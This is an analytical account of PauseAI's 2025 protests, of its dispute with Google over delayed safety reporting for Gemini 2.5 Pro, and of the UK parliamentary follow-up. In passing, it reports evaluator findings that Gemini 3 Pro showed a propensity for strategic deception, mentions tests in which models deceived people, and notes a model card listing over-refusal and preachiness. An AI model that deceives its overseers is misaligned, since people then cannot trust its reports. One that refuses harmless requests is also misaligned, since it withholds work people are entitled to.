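France gave the summit five themes: AI that serves the public, jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and international rules. PauseAI complained that this left "very little time" for safety. It had already petitioned the organizers to change the focus. On 4 February, *Thanks for supporting our petition* (Vinje, 2025) invited everyone who had signed to join the nearest protest.

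There was good evidence for the complaint. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the summit in France, but the French program included no follow-up on those promises, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI. Many of the companies published frameworks, but none presented one at the summit. They showed new products instead, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

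Safety did get attention elsewhere in Paris. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some on the loss of human control over advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio spoke at many of them. He had coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, a review of AI's capabilities and risks that came out a week before the summit. But PauseAI wanted to influence heads of government, who were mostly at the official events.

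Some local organizers went further than the central announcement. In Luma's *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, the London hosts wrote that France had "caved to lobbying pressure" and was refusing to discuss the threat of extinction. The Melbourne organizers also blamed lobbying. Neither group gave evidence, and France had reason to play down the dangers of AI even without lobbying, because President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion around the summit.

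### The demands and the Paris statement

PauseAI asked the organizers and delegates for treaties and regulations on serious and existential risks, international bodies to enforce them, and an exchange of best practices. None of these requests mentioned a pause. The announcement used the word only to describe PauseAI's own aims, perhaps because the network was trying to get safety back onto the agenda first. But Swan and Valentine Jones both reported that the protesters wanted a pause treaty, and the Brazzaville organizer called for an immediate halt.

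| PauseAI's request | Result in Paris |
|---|---|
| Make safety the focus | The statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, sustainability and cooperation |
| Treaties and regulations on existential risks | None |
| International bodies to enforce them | None; governments planned a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories on jobs |
| Share best practices on protection | The International AI Safety Report was available, but the statement did not mention it |

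The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final statement, in which participants set out priorities "to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides". CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, counts 58 countries and a few international organizations, probably the same total divided differently. He found nothing concrete in the statement about AI risks or safety. *The Paris Summit*, published by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, also found no substantial commitments on safety.

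The Paris summit was a setback for PauseAI even compared with Seoul, where ministers had at least promised to help identify the level at which AI's risks become severe. The protesters had reason to expect this, because a draft of the summit statement had leaked before the London protest and showed little progress on safety.

The list of signatories was also discouraging for a campaign that needed both the United States and China. China, which had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, did sign in Paris, but the text contained none of the controls PauseAI wanted. The United States did not sign in Paris, and its vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that hasty regulation could kill the technology.

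Britain also refused to sign. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The London protesters had asked Britain to do better than France, but the refusal did not commit Britain to seeking a stronger statement. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had not attended the summit, and within days Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute.

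Critics with much more influence than PauseAI shared its disappointment. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". PauseAI was not alone in wanting more attention to safety, but few of its allies on that point wanted a pause, and Anthropic was training the kind of models that PauseAI wanted to stop.

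The future of the summits was also in doubt. CSIS expected India to host the next one, but some European officials said they were considering asking for an end to the series so that governments could work through existing international bodies. PauseAI had planned its international protests around the summits. If the series ended, it would need new occasions to protest and a new forum in which to seek a treaty.

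### Less coverage than in May 2024

The February protests got much less press than those of May 2024, which TIME and WIRED had covered. The only known news articles are Valentine Jones's report in the local Westminster Extra and Swan's preview, which ran in both The Age and The Sydney Morning Herald. Swan quoted Joep Meindertsma and two local supporters, and reported that Australia's industry and science minister, Ed Husic, would not travel to Paris. No international outlet is known to have reported on the protests afterwards.

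Dates and places probably explain more of the difference than turnout does. In London, at least, about 20 people came both times. In May, everyone protested on the same Monday, and a reporter could write that evening about protests in thirteen countries. In February, the Melbourne protest was due on Saturday, the London protest took place on Sunday, and the New York protest was planned to continue until Tuesday, so there was no single day to report on. The London protesters also met outside Parliament at a weekend, when few politicians or officials would have been at work.

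San Francisco was not among the protest cities, although PauseAI had received some of its best American coverage there. OpenAI had an office in New York, but there was no news that weekend comparable to the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024.

The protests also faced far more competition for attention. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, including several dozen heads of state, and Vance gave his first foreign speech as vice president there. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a reasoning model that challenged American companies' lead, and the United States had a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. According to Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* (2025), governments had become less eager to restrain AI, which made a pause seem less likely and perhaps less worth reporting.

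Journalists looking for critics in Paris had plenty of others to choose from:

- On 7 February, students blocked a university building to protest against the summit, according to a statement from AGAIP (2025), an anti-industrial group.
- On 10 February, the philosopher Éric Sadin and a national journalists' union held a counter-summit on AI's effects on society and work, which an artists' association supported in Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025).
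- The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net had started a coalition called Hiatus to resist the spread of AI, as it explains in La Quadrature du Net's *AI Action Summit*.

These groups were mostly concerned with what AI was already doing to people, and journalists could report their complaints without taking a view on human extinction. A journalists' union could also easily publicize its own event. This helps explain why PauseAI went unnoticed in Paris, but not why it got so little coverage in other countries.

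The press was still interested in some AI protests. Later that month, Stop AI protested outside OpenAI in San Francisco and announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors. Fox 11 Los Angeles covered the protest in *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The protesters also called for further investigation into the death of a former OpenAI employee who had criticized the company, which gave the press a reason beyond the possible arrests to cover the protest. The protest also targeted a nearby company in a conflict that viewers could easily follow, while most of PauseAI's volunteers were asking for a change to the agenda of a meeting in another country.

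## The June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind in London

On Monday 30 June 2025, PauseAI protested near the London offices of Google DeepMind. It accused Google of releasing a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in breach of promises made at the Seoul summit. Anyone could check this accusation against published documents. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet.

### What Google had promised

PauseAI based its accusation on two of the eight Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed in May 2024. AGORA reproduces the commitments in full.

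In Commitment I, companies promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life, "including before deploying that model or system". Risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or a company's home government.

In Commitment VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments take part in assessing the risks of the companies' models.

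PauseAI did not cite commitment VII, which covers publication. Under that commitment, companies should "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the earlier commitments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. They should still share those details with trusted bodies, including their home governments (for Google, the United States). None of the eight commitments sets a deadline for a safety report or requires a company to let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test a model.

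### From release to safety report

AI companies usually describe a new model's abilities, limits and safety tests in a document called a model card or system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental" |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
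| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a model card that mentions no outside testers |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds results on dangerous capabilities and mentions outside testers without naming them |
| 30 June | 97 | PauseAI protests |
| 29 August | 157 | TIME reports who some of the testers were |

In the launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called the model Google's "most intelligent" and did not discuss safety tests. Google offered the model first to developers and subscribers, and within days to the hundreds of millions of people who used its free app. On 3 April, after this wider release, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, said there was no model card because the release was experimental, a limited way to collect feedback before the full launch.

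Journalists made the accusation long before PauseAI did. *Google breaks its promises*, an edition of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, asked Google whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, but Google's reply did not address the question.

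Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which appeared on 16 April, was short. It listed the kinds of tests the company had run before release and compared the model's rate of rule-breaking with that of an older one. The main safety limitations it listed were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". Google said it had also tested for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, but gave no results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". Google told Kahn and Nolan, for *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

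Google published the missing results after the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for 34 days. The model had not reached any of Google's "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm. But it had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which is set much lower to serve as an early warning, and it solved 4 of the 12 hardest problems in one set of hacking tests.

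### Which parts of the accusation hold

In its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI accused Google of "explicitly" violating commitment VIII but of violating only the "spirit" of commitment I.

The charge under commitment VIII is the stronger one. By the day of the protest, Google had published several documents about the model, but PauseAI found that none of them included the names of the outside testers or a statement of whether a government had been involved. Google could have met the commitment by saying that no government took part, but it had not done so. Three months had passed and journalists had asked Google directly, so it is a weak defense that the commitment sets no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for every model.

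Under commitment I, PauseAI complained that the first safety report came "almost a month" after the release and did not mention external testing. Neither complaint shows that Google broke the commitment as worded. Google had to assess the risks before release, which it said it had done, but it did not have to publish the results by then. The commitment required outside evaluations only "as appropriate". When PauseAI quoted it, they left out the words "internal and" before "external evaluations", which made outside testing look more central to the promise than it was.

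New information in August strengthened the complaint about testing. Google told TIME, which was preparing a story about a letter from British lawmakers, that it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it had given AISI the model only after the public release, too late for the institute to warn of any danger before the public was exposed to it. Google had let AISI evaluate earlier generations of Gemini, so it is unlikely to have objected to such testing in principle.

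TIME did not report when the other testers received the model. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes outside testing of a version released in May, so at least some of that testing also came too late to affect the March release. PauseAI could not have known about AISI's late access when it protested.

In August, Google said that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks". That answers a charge that it did no testing, but it does not explain why Google took five months to say whether a government was involved.

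People who worry about AI disagreed about how much the delay mattered. One critic argued online that requiring a report on the day of release would make companies rush their tests, and that allowing them a month would be better. The critic also thought most of the risk came from models companies used internally, before any public release. A defender of the accusation replied that the delay mattered mainly as evidence that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

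Bankston had suspected the same in April, though he acknowledged that Google might have finished its tests and withheld the results. The May update of the model card gives his suspicion some support, because Google wrote there that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. Google may therefore have relied partly on Gemini 2.0's results when it released Gemini 2.5.

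PauseAI also overstated the promises. Its event page said Google had pledged "rigorous testing" and "full transparency", but neither phrase appears in the commitments. In the Islington Tribune's preview of the protest, Foot reported the group as saying that companies had agreed to let independent bodies test models before release. Under the commitments, each company decides whether to do this.

An older promise fits the complaint about the missing results better than the Seoul commitments do. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models, including safety evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities. The model card of 16 April contained no such results. PauseAI mentioned this pledge only briefly, saying Google appeared to have violated it "at least in spirit". It had reason to concentrate on Seoul, because it wanted to protect the legitimacy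 of the AI summits, where it still hoped governments would negotiate a treaty.

### A mock trial in King's Cross

The protesters were due to gather at about 5:30 p.m. They staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind, with a judge and jury, in Handyside Street near the company's offices. A trial suited the accusation because PauseAI could present a written promise and a dated list of events as evidence. It was also more interesting to watch and photograph than a row of placards.

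Ella Hughes, who organized the protest, told Loubser that Google needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention", even if politicians were failing to act. Louis Bergman, who lobbies the United States Congress about AI, had flown in from Philadelphia. He wanted AI companies to face the same kind of regulation as a meat packer or a hairdresser. Another comparison, that AI companies are "less regulated than sandwich shops", appeared in a headline.

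PauseAI had changed its request shortly before the protest. On 21 June its event page still asked Google to "conduct proper external testing" before releasing models. In the final version, PauseAI asked for "timely and transparent reports" on the tests Google carried out before release. The new wording was closer to what Google had promised. PauseAI also made three detailed demands:

- define "deployment" so that any model the public can use counts as deployed;
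- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- state for each release which government agencies and outside groups are testing the model, and when.

PauseAI presented these demands as asking Google to "honour the promises they've already made". That fairly describes the demand to identify the testers, which commitment VIII more or less covers, but a timeline for reports and an agreed definition of deployment would have been new promises. The definition was still worth asking for, because Google had used the word "experimental" to explain why a model available to the public had no safety report.

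### Sixty protesters and sixty conference guests

Before the protest, PauseAI predicted "more than 100 attendees", and Foot repeated the number in his preview. The prediction was probably based on the number of sign-ups. An observer's list of that summer's demonstrations against AI put the turnout at about 60, without explaining where the figure came from. The following March, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put it at "just a few dozen people", while Loubser did not give a number.

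If about 60 people came, PauseAI was right to call the protest its biggest in a single place. The largest earlier crowd with a numerical estimate was 30 to 40 people, in San Francisco in October 2023, and Joseph Miller writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that none of the British group's previous protests had reached 50. The May 2024 protests may have drawn more people in total, but they were spread across as many as fourteen cities.

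PauseAI had gathered many of its most committed members in London for PauseCon, the network's first conference. PauseAI UK held it in Shoreditch, about two miles from Google DeepMind, on the Saturday and Sunday before the protest. Volunteers from around the world learned about community building, social media and digital organizing, and heard from speakers including Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. On its event page, PauseAI UK promised that the conference would end with "our largest protest to date".

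Miller later explained that people sign up for a conference more readily than for a protest, so organizers can fill the conference first and then ask its attendees to protest. He remembers about 60 volunteers at PauseCon, the same number the observer estimated for the whole protest.

Nobody seems to have recorded how many people attended both. PauseAI UK offered accommodation for up to 50 guests, so it must have expected a large share of attendees to come from outside London. If 30 of the 60 protesters were visitors, the other 30 were local, compared with about 20 people in Parliament Square in February. If 50 were visitors, only 10 were local, and London turnout had fallen. The protest is therefore good evidence that PauseAI could bring its scattered volunteers together, but only weak evidence of growing support in London.

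PauseAI also gathered volunteers in one city, whereas in May 2024 and February 2025 it had asked them to protest wherever they lived. Miller reports that the German branch left the conference with renewed purpose and organized a petition signed by 150 professors. The conference also led another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, to start and pay for a second PauseCon in Brussels.

### Coverage in Business Insider and the local press

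Business Insider reported the protest and mentioned the sandwich shops in its headline. The article described the courtroom scene and explained what Google had failed to publish, according to Briefly's summary, *Protesters accuse Google of breaking its promises on AI safety*. One protester argued that if Google got away with breaking its word, other laboratories would conclude that "safety promises aren't important".

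The Islington Tribune ran Foot's preview and Loubser's report. Both included the same statement from Google DeepMind, in which the company said it would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting" as the technology changed. Google had therefore prepared the statement before the protest and did not change it afterwards. In it, the company did not deny the accusation or say who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

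PauseAI got more international attention from this protest than from all its February protests combined. Business reporters could cover a famous company being accused of breaking a written promise, in a protest held at its own offices on a single evening, and this probably mattered more than turnout. Fortune had also established the facts in April, which made the story easier to check. PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, helped by linking to the articles and to archived copies of both versions of the model card.

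The local coverage focused less on the accusation. Loubser opened with the warning that AI could wipe everybody out, and gave much of her article to job losses and the danger of extinction. Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, told her that everyone would probably die if anyone built an AI that people could not control. Loubser summarized the Seoul promises in PauseAI's stronger wording, without "as appropriate" or "if at all", so her readers could not have judged how much of the accusation was true.

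### What a specific accusation changed

The protest was about whether Google had published a report by a certain date, which is a question of fact. A company can more easily dismiss a call for a pause as premature, as the British government did before Bletchley. People could also support the protest without believing that AI might cause human extinction or that a pause would help.

The narrower charge let PauseAI be more careful about present dangers, as Richard Ngo had urged before the Meta protest. On its page about the 2025 protest, PauseAI acknowledged that "today's AI models aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction". Its argument, which did not depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro being dangerous, was that companies that ignore their promises while the risks are low will be even harder to hold to them when the risks are high.

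Google could have met every demand by publishing its reports on time and naming its testers, without slowing its training of more powerful models. PauseAI wants controls to apply before training starts, but this protest was about what a company reports when it releases a finished model. The event page called a moratorium PauseAI's "ultimate goal", but the observer who estimated the turnout mistakenly concluded that the group was not specifically in favor of one. PauseAI's support for a moratorium had been clearer at its earlier protests.

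Singling out Google was also open to question, since other companies had similar or worse records. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first model card. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had not published a safety report for it by the end of August. Miller told TIME that PauseAI was concerned about other companies too and had chosen Google because it was nearby. That was a sensible reason for a group in London, and DeepMind's comparatively good reputation for safety made the accusation more newsworthy.

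### The hunger strike of September 2025

Another protest began outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 5 September, when Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, went on hunger strike. The protest did not originate with PauseAI, though its location and subject make it easy to mistake for a PauseAI action. The SF Standard (2025) reported that Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, had begun a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September. In his opening statement, reposted in Remmelt's (2025) *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi said he was there in support of Reichstadter.

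On the third day, Denys Sheremet, a co-founder of Together Against AI, traveled from Amsterdam to join him. Dazed's *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, based on interviews with both men, does not mention PauseAI. Miller also leaves the strike out of his account of PauseAI UK's year, though he lists a book launch party from the same month.

The hunger strikers' demand also differed from that of the June protesters. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. PauseAI had asked companies for a similar statement in October 2023, but in June 2025 it asked Google only for better reporting. Trazzi later worked with PauseAI, which held a screening in the British Parliament in October 2025 of his documentary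 about a proposed Californian AI law.

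## From protest to Parliament, contact with officials in 2025

After its protest at Google DeepMind on 30 June 2025, PauseAI UK took the same accusation to politicians. Its members emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter signed by about 60 parliamentarians. It held a film screening in Parliament in October and helped prepare a debate there in December.

### Written questions to ministers

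On 24 June, six days before the protest, an MP asked in writing whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *Google* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. PauseAI's event page was already online, so the campaign might have prompted the question.

Two more questions followed on 2 July, two days after the protest. One mentioned Gemini 2.5 Pro by name, according to Parallel Parliament. The other, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was about what the government was doing to make sure all the companies kept their Seoul promises. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, answered all three in nearly the same words, saying that the government expected the companies to "stand by their agreements" and that AISI was discussing safety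 frameworks with them.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, may have asked some of these questions, since she said in December that she had asked parliamentary questions about companies' compliance with international agreements. She did not sign PauseAI's letter, so concern about the issue seems to have extended beyond the people PauseAI recruited.

### The letter to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asked the head of Google DeepMind for the same three things as the June protest: a clear definition of deployment, a timeline for safety reports and details of outside testing.

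The letter described Google's promises more carefully than PauseAI had in June, acknowledging that Google had promised to use independent evaluators only "as appropriate". But it made Google's record look worse than it was. It said that "a month later, only a minimal 'model card' appeared", although the card had come out after 22 days, and it left out the 17 pages of test results that Google added on 28 April. It also did not mention a longer report that Google appeared to publish in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

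The letter contained no request for a pause. It mentioned the risk of human extinction, but a politician could sign it simply because they believed companies should keep their promises. The six signers PauseAI UK quotes on the same page talk about transparency, testing and ethics.

TIME and Nolan both reported 60 signers, while PauseAI UK's page now lists 63:

| Where the signers sat | Number |
|---|---|
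| House of Commons | 14 |
| House of Lords, including two bishops | 22 |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 |
| Welsh Parliament | 7 |

The best-known signers were in the House of Lords, including former defence secretary Des Browne, digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and human rights lawyer Shami Chakrabarti. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, told TIME that releasing an "experimental" model to the public was like selling a car and asking drivers to report when the brakes failed.

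The letter had support from members of more than ten parties. The 14 MPs who signed included all four Greens and all four members of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. Only three belonged to the governing Labour Party, which had about 400 MPs and could have turned the letter's requests into law. Another 27 signers sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which do not set British policy on frontier AI.

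PauseAI UK says its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. This could explain the signatures of the 14 MPs, and perhaps those from the three smaller legislatures, whose members also have constituents. Members of the House of Lords have no constituents, so PauseAI UK must have reached those 22 people in some other way, perhaps through direct approaches or personal contacts.

### What TIME learned about Gemini 2.5 Pro

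PauseAI UK gave TIME the letter before publishing it. Google's answers to the magazine showed that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did, so it had no pre-deployment access (the chance to test a model before its public release).

This was better evidence than anything PauseAI had in June, because it came from the company itself. TIME did not report how long after the release AISI got the model, or whether AISI had asked for it sooner. Google told TIME and Nolan that its models underwent checks "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Nolan's article in Fortune printed this without saying when AISI got the model, which could easily have misled her readers into assuming that AISI had tested it before the public used it.

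Google's later answers to a survey show why PauseAI wanted an agreed definition of deployment. The Future of Life Institute (2025), comparing companies' outside testing, reports that one or more outside evaluators had three to five weeks of continuous access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before deployment. The version named in the comparison dates from 6 May, six weeks after the public could first use the model. Google seems to have counted testing as "pre-deployment" if it came before a later version or the final one. By that definition, Google could say that outsiders had tested the model before deployment, even though PauseAI could object that the public already had access to it.

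There is no known reply to the letter from Hassabis. Google's statement to journalists did not accept any of the three requests.

### Did Google change its practice with Gemini 3 Pro?

PauseAI UK's strongest claim of influence is that Google gave AISI pre-deployment access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Joseph Miller lists this among the campaign's results, though he does not say that the letter caused it.

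Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, less than three months after the letter. In a section of Pichai's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, signed by Hassabis and a colleague, Google wrote that it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". They did not say when the access began, but the post was published on the day of the release, so it supports Miller's account.

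The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 models since November 2023 but has shared its results mostly with the government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI published the Frontier AI Trends Report, its first public overview of two years of testing, in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

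In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their models, as Google had with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The parliamentarian treated AISI's early access to Gemini 3 as a fact, but the evidence for it still comes from Google.

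Early access was also not quite what the letter had requested. PauseAI UK had asked Google to be open about who tested its models and when, and on that Google's record with Gemini 3 Pro was mixed:

| Request in the letter | What Google did with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| Count any publicly accessible model as deployed | Released it "in preview", but published safety results at the same time |
| Publish a timeline for all future safety reports | No known timeline |
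| Name the outside testers and give their dates | Named AISI and three companies in the launch post, without dates |

The first result was a clear improvement on the "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google says it tests for dangerous capabilities at the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, which is close to the definition PauseAI wanted. In a review of the model on his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz also wrote that he thought Google had done better than with Gemini 2.5.

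Mowshowitz still complained that Google did not name the outside testers in its safety documents. The launch post named some of them, but readers of the safety report could not tell which organization had made which findings, some of which were serious. One group of testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts thought this very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at hiding what it did. The outside testers had also tested an earlier version than the one Google released. Google said the two were similar and that the final one was not materially more capable.

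### Other reasons Google may have had

Google had several reasons to give AISI early access that had nothing to do with PauseAI:

- It had already promised to. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, according to Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government*. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named Google DeepMind as a partner of the institute that November.
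- It may have been returning to its usual practice. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google has worked with the institute since it opened to test its most capable models.
- European rules were changing. Google said in July 2025 that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, as the Future of Life Institute summarizes it, companies must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with exceptions for models already shown to be comparably safe and for cases where no evaluator can be found.
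- Its competitors were doing the same. The Future of Life Institute lists AISI among the outside testers of both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September.
- Gemini 3 Pro was better at hacking. It solved 11 of the 12 hardest problems in Google's cybersecurity test, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which gave Google more reason to consult outside specialists.
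- Journalists and officials were already pressing the company. Fortune (2025) reported the missing safety report in April, and Clark told MPs in July that AISI was in regular discussions with Google DeepMind.

Google most likely gave AISI early access because it was returning to its normal practice. It had worked with AISI for two years, and the late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro looks more like a lapse than a policy. The European code helps explain why Google used outside testers, but not why it chose a British government body, since the code lets companies use other qualified evaluators.

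The letter is more likely to have influenced what Google disclosed. Google first named testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro when TIME asked about the letter, and it volunteered the same four names when it launched Gemini 3. The matching names make some influence plausible, but Google may have copied its rivals, which already named their testers. Google does not mention PauseAI or the letter in the launch post or the safety report. Good evidence would be an internal message or an account from an AISI official that explains when and why Google changed its approach.

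Google announced a new research agreement with AISI on 11 December 2025, the day after Parliament debated AI safety. The timing is probably a coincidence, because Isaac and Larter describe the agreement as part of a wider collaboration with the British government. Google will share models, data and ideas for joint research, but Isaac and Larter do not say that AISI will see every new model before its release.

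### A film about a Californian law

In October, PauseAI UK showed Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB-1047 in Parliament. SB-1047 was a Californian bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, but the state's governor vetoed it in 2024. Miller says the screening helped inform MPs and peers about what a British AI bill might contain and the fight they should expect with technology companies. He does not say how many people attended or name any politician who did.

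The film may have influenced one speech in the December debate. Shockat Adam, an independent MP who had not signed the letter, told colleagues they "must heed the lessons from California", where he said intense lobbying had killed a popular bill. That closely matches the message Miller wanted politicians to take from the documentary. But Adam did not mention the film, and he could have learned about the bill from the news or another campaign group.

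### The Westminster Hall debate

On the afternoon of 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety for about 90 minutes in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the House of Commons. MPs can raise a subject there and get a minister's response, but they cannot vote on it. Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, lists five such debates that day, including ones on fracking and village schools. Getting a debate there is therefore much easier than changing a law.

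Miller says that PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped organize it, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted some of the speeches. The Hansard text, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, supports much of this. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked Miller and Jonathan Bostock "from PauseAI for their help in preparing for this debate" and urged MPs to read the briefing that PauseAI had sent them. He also thanked two other people for their help, and Hansard does not record who drafted each speech.

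Miller writes that "several of the MPs who signed" the letter later spoke in the debate, but only two did, Mohamed and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru. None of the other 18 MPs who spoke, including the minister, had signed it. Nobody mentioned the letter, the protest or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mohamed mentioned Google DeepMind only as an example of what AI can do well, because its researchers had won a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins.

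Mohamed raised PauseAI's main concern. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on the danger of losing control of AI, and described tests in which models had deceived people. He asked for an AI bill and perhaps a new parliamentary committee on AI, but not for a pause. He also complained that AISI relied on companies' goodwill, the weakness that the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute had exposed.

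Lake came closest to PauseAI's central demand. He supported a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely, and wanted Britain to bring the United States and China together at another safety summit. He attributed the proposal to Hinton and Bengio, who had signed a Future of Life Institute statement that October. The ban would be narrower than PauseAI's pause, which would also stop companies from training less powerful models.

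Most other speakers talked about harm that AI was already doing, including dangerous advice from chatbots to children, faked sexual images, fraud, bias against women, and the use of novels to train models without payment. Adam said the question was "not whether to halt its progression". Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, called it naive at best to expect hostile states to observe international rules on AI development. If he was right, those states could not be relied on to follow the treaty PauseAI wants.

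Dodds raised the issue closest to the letter's concerns. She said she did not completely agree with the government that AI companies were keeping to international agreements, and asked whether an AI bill would make companies test frontier models before release. In TIME's article on the letter, Miller had also argued that laws should replace voluntary commitments, which were "just not working". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary when PauseAI UK published the letter, had said before the 2024 election that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests.

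Narayan, replying for the government, did not promise a bill. He said ministers "do not speculate on legislation" and that regulators should deal with most AI where people use it, for example in hiring or lending. He praised AISI for testing more than 30 models and making them safer in partnership with the companies. He answered Lake by listing Britain's work with allies and in international bodies, but did not say whether the government would support a prohibition. He did not respond to Dodds's doubts about the companies' compliance.

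PauseAI was also competing with other campaigners for MPs' attention. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, noticed people in the public gallery from ControlAI, another group worried about superintelligence, which was running its own campaign among MPs and peers. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, warned that Britain could need mandatory safety standards within two years, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*. If an MP repeated a campaigner's argument without thanking PauseAI, the argument could have come from either group.

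### Contact outside Britain

PauseAI's contact with officials elsewhere is harder to trace. Joep Meindertsma's meeting with a European commissioner's office did not go ahead as planned in May 2023. In the United States, Louis Bergman lobbied Congress, but it is unclear which offices PauseAI US reached or what they did as a result.

Miller's examples from other chapters mostly involve public figures, not officials, and he does not report any government response to the German professors' petition. The second PauseCon, held in Brussels in February 2026, ended with a day in the European Parliament. Speakers included Brando Benifei, a main author of the European Union's AI Act, and several participants later met their own MEPs. Miller traces these contacts, which came after the protests of 2023 to 2025, to the conference rather than to a protest.

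### What the protest contributed

Google responded differently to the protest and the letter when it was asked whether AISI had been involved in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune asked in April, and Google did not answer, as PauseAI notes in its timeline of the dispute. In June, around 60 people protested about the same omission, and Google again left this information out of its statement. In August, TIME, which had a letter from 60 politicians, asked the question, and Google answered.

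The politicians' names probably made the difference, since PauseAI's accusation had hardly changed. But TIME may also have pressed harder than earlier reporters, and by August Google could at least say that AISI had received the model, which may not have been true in April.

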